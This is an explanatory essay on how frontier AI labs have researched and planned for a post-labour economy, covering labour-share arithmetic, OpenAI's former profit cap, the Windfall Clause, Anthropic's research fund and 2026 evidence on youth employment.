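# How AI labs have planned for an economy with less human work, and why competition limits what they carry out

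## What a post-labour economy is and what counts as a company's plan for one

A post-labour economy is one in which most people can no longer earn a living from work because machines do it more cheaply. No country has such an economy. Some AI companies have a particular reason to think about one because they are trying to build those machines. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has defined its goal as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Since 2019, OpenAI and other frontier labs (companies that develop some of the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind) have proposed ways to share the proceeds of AI, including limits on investors' returns, company shares set aside for the public, national investment funds, taxes on AI, regular cash payments and shorter working weeks. These range from a line in a blog post to binding contract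 terms.

Economists use the term a little differently. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) divide the possible transformation into two stages. In their "post-labor economy", work provides a much smaller share of national income, but humans still do most of the consuming. In a later "AGI-centered" economy, autonomous AI systems also use a growing share of resources for their own purposes. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) The labs' plans mostly concern the post-labour stage, in which the problem is how people get an income. Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, as the paper's Brookings Institution page discloses, but Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

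A recession or a burst of automation can put millions of people out of work without creating a post-labour economy, provided they later find other jobs that pay enough to live on. In the meantime, they need temporary support, such as unemployment insurance, retraining and perhaps help with moving. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes much the same distinction. The task changes from temporary support to replacing the income of a large share of the workforce only in the most severe of its three unemployment scenarios.

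Jobs can also survive while their pay shrinks. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an extreme case, in which compute (the chips and data centres that run AI) can perform all economically valuable work. Humans may keep some jobs that growth does not depend on, but their wages settle at the cost of the compute that would reproduce their work. If, say, $4 of compute could do an hour of bookkeeping, no employer would have much reason to pay a bookkeeper more than $4 an hour. People could therefore keep their jobs without sharing in economic growth (Fortune, 2026). Whether this economy is post-labour in the sense defined above depends on the price of compute. If compute is scarce, wages might still cover living costs, but if it is very cheap, full employment and widespread poverty could coexist.

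A chosen cut in hours is different from underemployment. If a firm shortens the week from 40 hours to 32 and keeps weekly pay the same, hourly pay rises by 25% and the workers take a productivity gain as free time. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published in April 2026, uses the term "efficiency dividends" for AI gains that reach workers as free time, higher pay or better benefits. If weekly pay instead falls by a fifth along with the hours, and the workers didn't choose the cut, the same 32-hour week is underemployment.

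### The labour share

The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers rather than to the owners of capital. Suppose a country produces 100 billion a year, workers receive 60% of it, and the government charges a 15% payroll tax on wages. AI then raises output by half while the labour share drops to 30%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output (billions) | 100 | 150 |
| Labour share | 60% | 30% |
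| Wages | 60 | 45 |
| Profits and other capital income | 40 | 105 |
| Payroll tax at 15% | 9 | 6.75 |

The country is 50% richer, but wages and payroll tax revenue have both fallen by a quarter, while capital income has more than doubled. The government would have to raise the payroll tax rate to 20% to collect the old 9 billion from wages alone. Alternatively, a tax of just over 2% on capital income would make up the shortfall. The government would probably also need to spend more, because people who lost wages are likely to claim support.

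A falling labour share does not by itself make workers poorer. If it had dropped only to 40% in this example, wages would still be 60 billion, and the owners of capital would have taken the whole gain. Restrepo's result that labour's share of output converges to zero does not require a cut in anyone's pay either, because the share can vanish when compute and output keep growing faster than total wages.

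The ratio still matters for governments because it limits how much they can raise by taxing labour. Korinek and Lockwood show that this limit, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches one. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI output, gives their formula for the limit as (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to tax. If ε is 0.5, the limit is about 46% of output when capital's share is 40%, 26% when it is 70%, and 5% when it is 95%.

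ITIF, a Washington technology-policy think tank, accepts in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) that a dramatic and persistent fall in labour's share of income would erode the tax base. It considers such a fall highly unlikely because displaced workers are unlikely to leave the labour market for good. This argument deals with employment better than with pay, since the labour share also falls if workers return at much lower wages.

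The disagreement is over whether some essential work will still need people. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model this with a production function in which human thinking and AI can be either complements or substitutes. As long as they are complements, AI is a tool, and more of it leaves human work with a lasting share of income. Once AI can perform every essential task alone, it can replace people, and the labour share falls steeply. Workers' recovery from earlier waves of automation is good evidence about what happens when AI is a tool, but rather weak evidence about what happens when it is a full substitute. Korinek and Lockwood focus on scenarios with heavy displacement but grant that it is not certain, since demand for some human-produced goods and services may remain.

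### Taxing income afterwards, or spreading ownership beforehand

Most welfare states redistribute income by taxing part of what people and firms earn and spending it on benefits or services. A universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no condition of work or need, counts as redistribution if taxes fund it. The alternative, which economists call pre-distribution, gives people a share of assets before those assets produce income. Examples are a public wealth fund (a state-managed investment fund whose assets or returns belong to all citizens), "universal basic capital", in which each person holds a stake directly, and company shares set aside for the public, as with the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

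In the example above, a public fund that owned a tenth of the country's capital would have been entitled to 4 billion before AI and 10.5 billion after it, with no new tax. Korinek and Lockwood accordingly treat ownership measures as preparation. These measures work as insurance. If AI turns out to be modest, the stake yields a modest return, and if AI takes most of the economy, everyone already owns a piece. However, somebody has to give the stake up or sell it to the public early, before anyone knows what it will be worth, which is an immediate cost for a young company that pays its staff and investors in shares.

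How much this matters depends on who owns capital now. Growiec and colleagues cite US figures on the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. A shift from wages to capital therefore moves income from a source spread fairly widely to one held by a small minority. Growiec and colleagues conclude that inequality would fall for long only under measures aimed at the ownership of capital, such as compute and robots, or at the income from it. Universal basic capital could do this, and so could a basic income if it is financed by capital taxes and rises with capital income. On this view, tying the scheme to the growing part of the economy matters more than whether it works through taxes or ownership. Their model also allows for foreign-owned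 capital and AI, whose earnings leave the country. A state without a frontier lab could see its labour share fall while much of the new profit goes abroad.

### The companies and their legal forms

A lab's legal form affects who could object if it gave money away, and who could complain if it did not.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. This allows directors to be generous but does little to force them to, because under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue directors for failing to strike the balance. Anthropic has added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board.

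OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, its business has been a public benefit corporation controlled by a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints the directors and held about 26% of the shares after the reorganisation, so it both oversees the company and is one of the largest beneficiaries of its profits.

Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, Google's publicly listed parent company. It has no investors of its own to whom it could promise lower returns, and no separate shares to set aside. Alphabet's board, which answers to shareholders in the usual way, would have to decide on any large plan to share DeepMind's gains. Meta's AI work is in the same position.

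### The stages of execution

A company's plan for a post-labour economy is a measure the company has published, funded or signed that would change who receives the proceeds of AI or who bears the loss of work. An executive's remark in an interview that people will one day need a basic income does not count. Plans differ greatly in how far they have progressed, and most of the difference can be described in six stages.

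| Stage | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | The company has described a measure for discussion | OpenAI's public wealth fund, April 2026 |
| Proposal to government | The company has recommended a specific public policy | Anthropic's call for wider eligibility and investment choice in existing US capital accounts |
| Pledge | The company has promised its own money or action, with terms still to come | Anthropic's $150 million national fellowship programme |
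| Funded programme | Money is available under stated terms | OpenAI's pilot grants of up to $100,000 for research on its policy ideas |
| Binding commitment | A contract, charter or law allows someone to enforce the promise | The cap of 100 times their investment on the returns of OpenAI's first outside investors, 2019 |
| Payment received | People outside the company have the money | $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people in a US cash trial by the non-profit OpenResearch |

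Each measure has its own stage, so one document can contain measures at several stages. OpenAI described its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", but in the same newsletter said it was setting up the grants. These only just qualify as a funded programme, because they pay for the study of a public wealth fund and put no money into one. Anthropic's framework makes definite recommendations for moderate unemployment but is still at the idea stage for unprecedented unemployment, the case closest to a post-labour economy. For that case, Anthropic lists basic income, sovereign wealth models and equity-sharing as things a response "might include" and says it is less certain of the right answers.

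Plans don't always move through these stages in order. OpenResearch's participants received cash even though no contract obliged any lab to share its profits. The money came from donors, including OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The parties to a binding commitment can also agree to change it, as happened with OpenAI's profit cap.

### Employment in late 2026

Most of these plans are for conditions that have not yet arrived. The clearest signs of strain are among young people looking for a first job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, used US payroll records through June 2026 and found no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers, up from 15% a year earlier. Since ChatGPT's release in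 November 2022, employment had fallen by about 11% in the exposed group and grown by about 10% in the comparison group. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more, and base pay had changed much less than employment.

French researchers Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported similar findings in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France. Permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations, but contract terminations had fallen too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

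Canadian figures suggest the opposite. According to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), Statistics Canada compared the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months before August 2026. The hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, and from 3.2% to 3% in the jobs most open to substitution. If AI were the main cause, we would expect hiring to fall more in the second group.

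Even where the gap is clear, researchers dispute its cause. HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* reports that Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler analysed 243 million hiring records from four English-speaking countries and found that AI's apparent effect on junior hiring largely disappears once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a gap after their own adjustment for remote work, though it shrank when they accounted for education. They describe their results as descriptive rather than causal.

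None of this rules out a post-labour economy later, and the American gap is still widening. But a scheme meant for mass displacement will have paid nothing by late 2026 whether or not the company behind it is sincere, so the absence of payments is weak evidence that the company has backed away. It would be stronger evidence if the company loosened a commitment it had already made, or declined to bind itself while it would still have to give up little to do so.

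## Economic research and planning inside the labs

Planning for a post-labour economy could mean researching how AI will affect work, or deciding what the lab itself would do, such as how much profit it would give up and when. OpenAI and Anthropic employ economists and regularly publish their research, but outsiders know almost nothing about such decisions.

The evidence also varies in strength. A published paper is good evidence of what a company's staff have studied, but the company chooses what to publish. Regulatory filings are more reliable on money and ownership because false statements carry legal penalties, but they rarely describe unsettled discussions. Emails and memos released as court exhibits are the best evidence of what executives told one another, though lawyers pick them to win a case. Press reports from inside a company often depend on anonymous sources. Former employees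 know their own team well, but they may have left angry and may never have heard what the executives discussed.

### OpenAI

It isn't entirely clear who wrote OpenAI's best-known economic document, a 13-page paper from April 2026 that proposed a public wealth fund and efficiency dividends. OpenAI told its newsletter readers that its policy and researcher teams developed the ideas together. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, attributed the paper to the global affairs team, which handles the company's dealings with governments. Both accounts could be true if researchers supplied some of the ideas and the global affairs staff wrote them up. On the day of publication, OpenAI put researcher Adrien Ecoffet and chief futurist Joshua Achiam on stage with Altman to discuss the ideas.

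OpenAI published the ideas before inviting research on them. According to an update on the web page for its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company had received more than 400 responses by 9 June and was still reviewing potential grant recipients.

OpenAI's economists mostly study how people use ChatGPT at work and which jobs might change soon. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), the broadest of these studies, covers 921 occupations and about 148 million US jobs. For each occupation, OpenAI considered whether AI can do a meaningful share of the tasks, whether a person is still central to delivering the service or taking responsibility for it, and whether lower prices would raise demand enough to offset the gain in productivity. Data entry is at risk on all three counts. Tutoring is less at risk, because families who can't afford a tutor today might hire one if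 AI lowered the price. OpenAI put 18% of jobs at relatively high risk of automation, expected 24% to reorganise, thought 12% could grow, and saw less immediate change for the other 46%.

Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) treated this as fairly cheerful news, and for the next few years it may be. But the 46% includes electricians, plumbers and roofers, whom OpenAI put there because AI cannot currently do the physical part of their work. A classification based on abilities close to AI's present ones is little help in predicting what the economy would look like if OpenAI built the systems it is aiming for.

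OpenAI also observed that unemployment since early 2024 had risen more in some less-exposed occupations than in those it considers most at risk. It added that AI's effects might appear first in hiring, entry-level jobs or wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found their gap in the hiring of young people.

Later studies focused on how people currently use AI. OpenAI's *How AI is Expanding What People Do at Work* analyzed more than 800,000 messages from US users and found that 16.8% of work-related messages concerned tasks from someone else's occupation, such as a salesperson exploring data that an analyst would once have handled. A follow-up, OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), found that some of these tasks become a regular part of how people use AI. This might make jobs broader and more interesting, or it might mean that a firm needs fewer analysts, and message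 logs can't show which.

OpenAI has also opened a platform for essays on a future with AGI. *The future of the firm*, by OpenAI staff members Asirvatham and Mokski, discusses whether pay disparity will rise or fall, among other questions. They state that the views are their own, so the essay is poor evidence of company planning.

### The disputed departures

OpenAI's economic researchers used to belong to its AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage. OpenAI disbanded the team in October 2024 and moved the economists elsewhere in the company, as Fortune (2024) reported. Brundage, who was leaving OpenAI, said he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important because the company had become so prominent and its publications were subject to review from so many angles.

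In December 2025, the magazine WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms, such as lost jobs, and that at least two members of the economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September and wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's summary of the report, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* said that Aaron Chatterji, the chief economist who manages this research, reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer.

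OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji and that the team's analysis covers disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had already answered Cunningham's complaint in an internal message. He wrote that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that it was "expected to take agency for the outcomes" because it was the company putting AI into the world.

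The evidence that Cunningham left unhappy is fairly good. His staff page at METR, the non-profit AI evaluator where he now works, confirms that he was an economist on the team, and WIRED had sources for his message and saw Kwon's reply. The evidence that OpenAI suppressed research is weaker, because it comes from anonymous sources and neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies a particular study that OpenAI withheld. Kwon's message fits either reading, since a company that takes responsibility for outcomes might publish bad news along with a remedy or withhold it until it has one. Friedlander's reply is about how much research OpenAI does and doesn't address the complaint about which findings it releases.

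In OpenAI's favor, it has been open about some of the risks to jobs. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged two months before the WIRED story that some jobs would disappear, and the company's April 2026 study put roughly 27 million US jobs (18% of 148 million) in the high-risk group. But nobody outside can tell what it decided not to publish, and economists who answer to the executive in charge of political relations have a reason to be cautious even if he never blocks a paper.

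Private discussion might also have surfaced in the exhibits in Musk v. OpenAI, Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's move away from its non-profit form, or in the New Yorker's investigation of OpenAI, published on the same day as the April 2026 policy paper. According to Goldman, the magazine spent a year and a half on the story and raised questions about Altman's trustworthiness, including on AI safety. No internal plan for supporting people who lose work to AI has come to light from either source. That is weak evidence that no such plan exists, since neither the lawyers nor the reporters were mainly looking for one.

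### Anthropic

Anthropic's economic research began with the Economic Index, which tracks what people use its AI model, Claude, for. Automated classifiers label a sample of conversations and match them to the tasks that make up different occupations. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) also rated how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a tool built mainly for programmers, than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's product for office tasks. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more of the work when doing similar tasks. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork but a single prompt in Claude Code. An assistant that needs a person at every step is more likely to support that person's job than one that needs a single instruction.

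The same edition linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. About 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which account for only 4% of US employment, so the survey reflects people who already use Claude a lot. The Index can show that people are handing more work to Claude, but not whether anyone lost a job or took a pay cut as a result.

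Anthropic has recruited prominent economists to interpret this material. In April 2025, it formed an Economic Advisory Council of outside economists, partly to guide the Index (Anthropic, 2025). In March 2026, it set up the Anthropic Institute under co-founder Jack Clark and merged three research teams into it, including its economics team. Korinek, until then an unpaid adviser, took leave from the University of Virginia to join the staff, and Zoë Hitzig came from OpenAI, where she had studied AI's social and economic effects. According to Anthropic, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, has joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust and will advise on the economic research.

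The Institute's research agenda is the closest public equivalent to internal planning for a post-labour economy. In it, Anthropic (2026) listed questions such as which mechanisms could spread the gains from AI, and whether AI companies could work with governments to slow the spread of AI in particular sectors, much as central banks use interest rates to restrain inflation. Anthropic also promised that the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes", but its examples were about releasing data and handling cyber threats, and none concerned profits or prices.

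### Anthropic's research fund

Anthropic's spending on outside research has grown a great deal. In June 2025, Anthropic launched the Economic Futures Program, which offered grants of up to $50,000 and held policy symposia in Washington and London (Anthropic, 2025). A year later, the company committed $200 million to an Economic Futures Research Fund. Fortune (2026) found few details at the launch, but Anthropic published them in July in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026).

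Most projects will receive between $5 million and $30 million, and the fund won't directly finance projects below $1 million. At that size, $200 million pays for between 7 and 40 projects. Anthropic said it had struggled to manage many small grants and thought large grants would do more good. Universities, research institutes and non-profits with a record of large field experiments can apply, but individuals can't apply on their own.

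Several of the projects Anthropic wants to fund would test the measures that a post-labour economy might need. They include:

- long-lasting cash payments at a level people can live on, with no conditions attached
- randomised trials of accounts that give people a stake in AI-driven growth before any disruption arrives
- comparisons of taxes on profits, capital gains, compute and automation
- guaranteed public-service jobs for displaced workers
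- a "fire drill" in which a whole US state rapidly expands its retraining programmes.

Even these sums are small for income experiments. The OpenResearch trial's payments of $1,000 a month came to $36 million, before research costs. A payment someone could live on might be $2,000 a month, and at that rate a $30 million grant would support 250 people for five years if it had no other costs. Such a trial could show what people do with their time when they don't need a wage, but not what happens to rents, wages or public finances when everyone gets the money, which is the harder question about a universal basic income.

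Like OpenAI's much smaller grants, the fund pays for research. It doesn't commit Anthropic to sharing its own gains.

### What Anthropic's economists have found

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030 under three assumptions about AI, without assigning them probabilities. It treats the economy as a huge number of tasks, each performed by workers or by capital. In the model, AI takes over some tasks in "cognitive" occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs. Because tasks complement one another, cheaper office work raises demand for work that AI can't do, such as construction. People who lose cognitive jobs look for work elsewhere, but changing occupation is slow, so unemployment rises.

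Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, the public version of the model, gives GDP and the labour share for each scenario. The two income columns below follow from those figures.

| Scenario for 2030 | US GDP (trillions) | Labour share | Labour income (trillions) | Capital income (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 | 59.4% | $20.3 | $13.8 |
| Substantial | $36.3 | 56.1% | $20.4 | $15.9 |
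| Extreme | $44.4 | 45.2% | $20.1 | $24.3 |

The economy is $10 trillion larger in the extreme scenario than in the modest one, but workers as a group get none of the difference. In the extreme scenario, pay ends up 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations than it would have been without AI, and 34% higher in all other occupations. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

Even this is not a post-labour economy. The economists left out rapid progress in robotics, which is why manual workers do so well and largely why the economists stopped at 2030. Part of the gain to capital may also be temporary. In standard models, firms eventually build enough new machines to bring the return on capital back to normal, and the productivity gains then go to wages. But this happens only if people still have tasks that machines can't do more cheaply.

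Eighteen outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Pascual Restrepo, commented on a draft. Anthropic published some of the criticisms it had not yet resolved. Some reviewers doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

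Clark concluded from the extreme case that "policymakers should get ready to spend", as he told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). His advice is for governments, and the paper does not commit Anthropic to anything. Korinek and colleagues state that their views are not necessarily the company's, and Korinek gave a similar warning in *Transformative AI* (2026), a Bank of England lecture.

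Anthropic has also studied its own workforce. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as AI agents took on more work. By August 2026, agents working interactively with staff logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) drew on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. These companies described few layoffs but reduced hiring, which fits the American payroll evidence, although Claude customers are not a random sample of employers.

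### Google DeepMind and the other developers

Google DeepMind has shown its interest in the economics of AGI mainly through job adverts. In April 2025 it sought a scientist to study how AGI would affect economics, law, health and education, according to 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist*. By January 2026 it was looking for a Chief AGI Economist in London (Business Today, 2026). A similar advert, for a Director of AGI Economics, offered the chance to lead a new area of research covering "the future of scarcity, and the distribution of power and resources".

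These adverts are good evidence that someone at DeepMind wants to understand a post-labour economy, but not that the company has a plan for one. No DeepMind proposal for sharing Alphabet's gains is publicly known.

There is no public evidence that Microsoft, Meta, Musk's xAI or the leading Chinese developers have a comparable research programme on a post-labour economy, or an internal plan to prepare for such an economy. They may do such work privately, but a lab considering a costly commitment has no public sign that these rivals are considering one too.

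### Can a lab study its own effects?

Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Goldman that OpenAI was "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out". She thought this was a reason to make sure OpenAI didn't have the final say, but not a reason to dismiss its proposals.

The bias can run in either direction. A lab that expects a political backlash has a reason to play down job losses. But a lab that sells AI to employers benefits when people believe AI can do a lot of work, so the figure of six hours of agent work for every hour of human work is both an advertisement and a warning. Critics have accused OpenAI of hiding bad news and Anthropic of exaggerating it. eWeek reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called Anthropic's warnings a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that the company was frightening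 people to get rules that suit it.

The labs' best reply is that somebody has to study the usage data and only they have it. Anthropic makes this case for its Institute, which it says has information that only the builders of frontier AI possess. This is true of conversation logs and of what happens inside the labs, but much less true of employment, pay and the labour share, which researchers can measure from payroll records, tax data and official surveys. The best evidence so far on young workers came from payroll records, which no lab had to supply. Usage data is most valuable when combined with those sources, for example to check whether the firms that delegate most to AI are the ones that stop hiring.

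Outsiders can now do some of this themselves. Anthropic publishes datasets with its Index, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (October 2026) provides figures on 165 kinds of work activity in nearly 100 countries for researchers to match with other economic data. The figures cover consumers' use of ChatGPT, and OpenAI chose the categories. Such releases let other people check what a lab has published, but they don't address the complaint WIRED reported, which was about research that never came out. A lab could answer that complaint by announcing its studies in advance and committing to publish the results whatever they show.

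## Profit caps and promises to share a windfall

Neither OpenAI's research programme nor Anthropic's obliges the company to share its profits. But in 2019, OpenAI limited what its investors could earn and promised anything above the limit to its non-profit parent. The same year, a group of researchers proposed a similar promise that any AI company could sign. OpenAI dropped its limit in October 2025. As far as the public record shows, the non-profit had received nothing under the promise by then.

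### OpenAI's capped-profit company

OpenAI (2024) said it raised $137 million in cash donations as a non-profit but estimated in 2019 that it would need about $10 billion to build AGI. Investors would want a return, so OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the non-profit (OpenAI, 2019). A profit cap limits the total return an investor may receive, and any excess goes to a charity or the public. OpenAI's caps applied to outside investors and to employees with a stake in the company. OpenAI negotiated the caps in advance, limited first-round returns to 100 times the investment, and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds.

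TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would have to return $1 billion before the cap had any effect. If the same stake earned $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would receive the other $4 billion. The first round raised a little over $100 million, so its investors could have taken more than $10 billion before they reached their caps.

Some people doubted at the time that such a high cap would make OpenAI any different from other start-ups. OpenAI answered that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff. A cap of 100 times only matters if that is roughly true. The cap was a promise about a windfall, meaning profit from AI large enough to be a noticeable share of world output. It would have done little for the public if OpenAI had become an ordinary successful software company.

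Later caps were much tighter. Microsoft was not part of the first round, and Fortune (2019) reported that subsequent investors would have different caps. Microsoft's terms became public in May 2026 at the Musk v. OpenAI trial. In a January 2023 memo reported by GeekWire, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told its board to expect a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, or about seven times the amount invested. According to California Insider, the $92 billion was to rise by 20% a year from 2025, on top of an adjustment for inflation. Even without inflation, it would become $191 billion after four increases and $570 billion after ten. Returns growing by 15% a year would never have caught up with a limit growing by 20%.

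The forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* drew on press reports of the 20% rise and noted that OpenAI had never acknowledged the rise. It suggested thinking of OpenAI as a company that tends to negotiate caps with its investors, which is more accurate than imagining a single cap on the whole company.

OpenAI left some room for changes, writing in 2019 that it "may update our implementation as the world changes". The cap was still a binding commitment in the sense used here, because the non-profit had a right to the excess and investors had signed agreements that put OpenAI's charter ahead of their returns. OpenAI also allowed only board members without a financial stake to vote when the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

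### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profit so large that they could earn it only through a fundamental, economically transformative breakthrough in AI. The money would go to the common good, including help for people whose jobs AI had eliminated.

The Windfall Clause measures profit against world output, whereas OpenAI measured it against what each investor had put in. The clause works like an income tax, with a higher rate on each successive band of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues gave the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, and assumed that world output that year would be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The table applies their provisional rates to that example.

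| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on that band | Profit in the band (billions) | Payment (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 | $24.12 |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 | $464 |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 | $488.12 |

The company would give away just under 10% of its profit. Almost all of the payment comes from the third band, and a company below that band would owe very little. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with a profit of $1 trillion would pay $9 billion, or less than 1%. The frontier labs that sell shares to investors are far below the first threshold. Anthropic would have owed nothing under the clause for the first nine months of 2026, when it made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, according to the share-sale filing cited in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque,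 2026).

The clause appeals mainly because a company can make the promise cheaply while a windfall is still unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues supposed that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060, and that it would then owe $488 billion every year for ever. They discounted those payments at 10% a year, roughly what internet software companies paid for capital, and got an expected cost of $649 million. This was about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. Their inputs seem to give about $1.1 billion instead, but that is still tiny compared with $488 billion a year.

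The cost depends heavily on how likely and how close the windfall is. If a company saw a 20% chance of the same payments starting in ten years, the expected cost by the same method would be about $414 billion. This is nearly half of the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in June 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The best time to sign is therefore before anyone takes the windfall seriously, which may already have passed for a company that believes its own forecasts.

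The clause can also lower the share price of a company that needs investors, even if it costs the company little this year. O'Keefe and colleagues required that companies that sign stay competitive with those that don't. Their rates meet this requirement for annual spending, since a young company pays nothing. But people who buy shares in a loss-making AI lab are paying largely for the small chance of enormous success, and the clause reduces their return in exactly that case.

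### Objections to the clause

Some critics would prefer to tax the windfall and let elected governments spend it. O'Keefe and colleagues granted that taxation might be better overall, but argued that the clause, unlike a tax, needs only a willing company rather than a political majority, and that the money it raised could cross borders. They also suggested that it could release a company from its promise if taxes and donations together became too heavy. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats the clause as a middle way because taxes alone might not be enough if a few labs earn monopoly profits.

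A company might also hide its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues worried about contractual loopholes and strategic accounting, and thought careful drafting could solve only part of the problem. Even without cheating, a company could spend all its revenue on more data centres and report no profit for years, while its shareholders grew rich from the rising share price. A clause that counts only profit would miss that gain. OpenAI, for example, was losing more money than it made when it reached its $852 billion valuation.

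Directors of an ordinary American company must act in its best interests. O'Keefe and colleagues believed that directors could still lawfully promise away hundreds of billions of dollars, because courts judge a corporate gift by what it was worth when the directors approved it. They compared the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2005, when the company had recently been valued at $100 million. Those options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, but they were reasonable pay when Facebook issued them.

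The comparison works well for legality but less well for enforcement. Zuckerberg knew what Facebook owed him and had good reason to collect it. The beneficiaries of a Windfall Clause are nearly everyone, and most of them would have neither a contract nor a lawyer. A body such as a charity would have to hold the claim for them, and it could agree to change the terms. Once a windfall looks likely, the company has a strong incentive to ask for changes, because hundreds of billions of dollars are at stake. This is the hardest objection to answer by better drafting, and OpenAI's cap tested it, since a non-profit already held the claim.

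### How the cap ended

An early change loosened Microsoft's cap by raising it 20% a year. In September 2024, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's stunning $150 billion valuation hinges on upending corporate structure, sources say* (2024), investors in a $6.5 billion funding round would accept a $150 billion valuation only if OpenAI changed its structure and removed its profit cap. Otherwise, the two sides would have to renegotiate, probably at a lower price. ITPro's *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure* cited another Reuters report that OpenAI had promised to remove the cap within two years.

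Holmes, Drew and Koehn reported in *Why Microsoft Will Likely Keep Its Iron Grip on OpenAI’s Future Profits* that some investors hoped Microsoft would give up its right to a large share of future profits, because that right lowered the value of newer investors' shares. Microsoft could veto any change to that right. The old structure was therefore awkward for new investors even apart from the cap on their own returns.

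OpenAI explained its reasons in December 2024. It wrote that major companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI and that investors, at this scale, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In other words, they wanted ordinary shares. At the time, OpenAI also planned to end the non-profit's control of the business.

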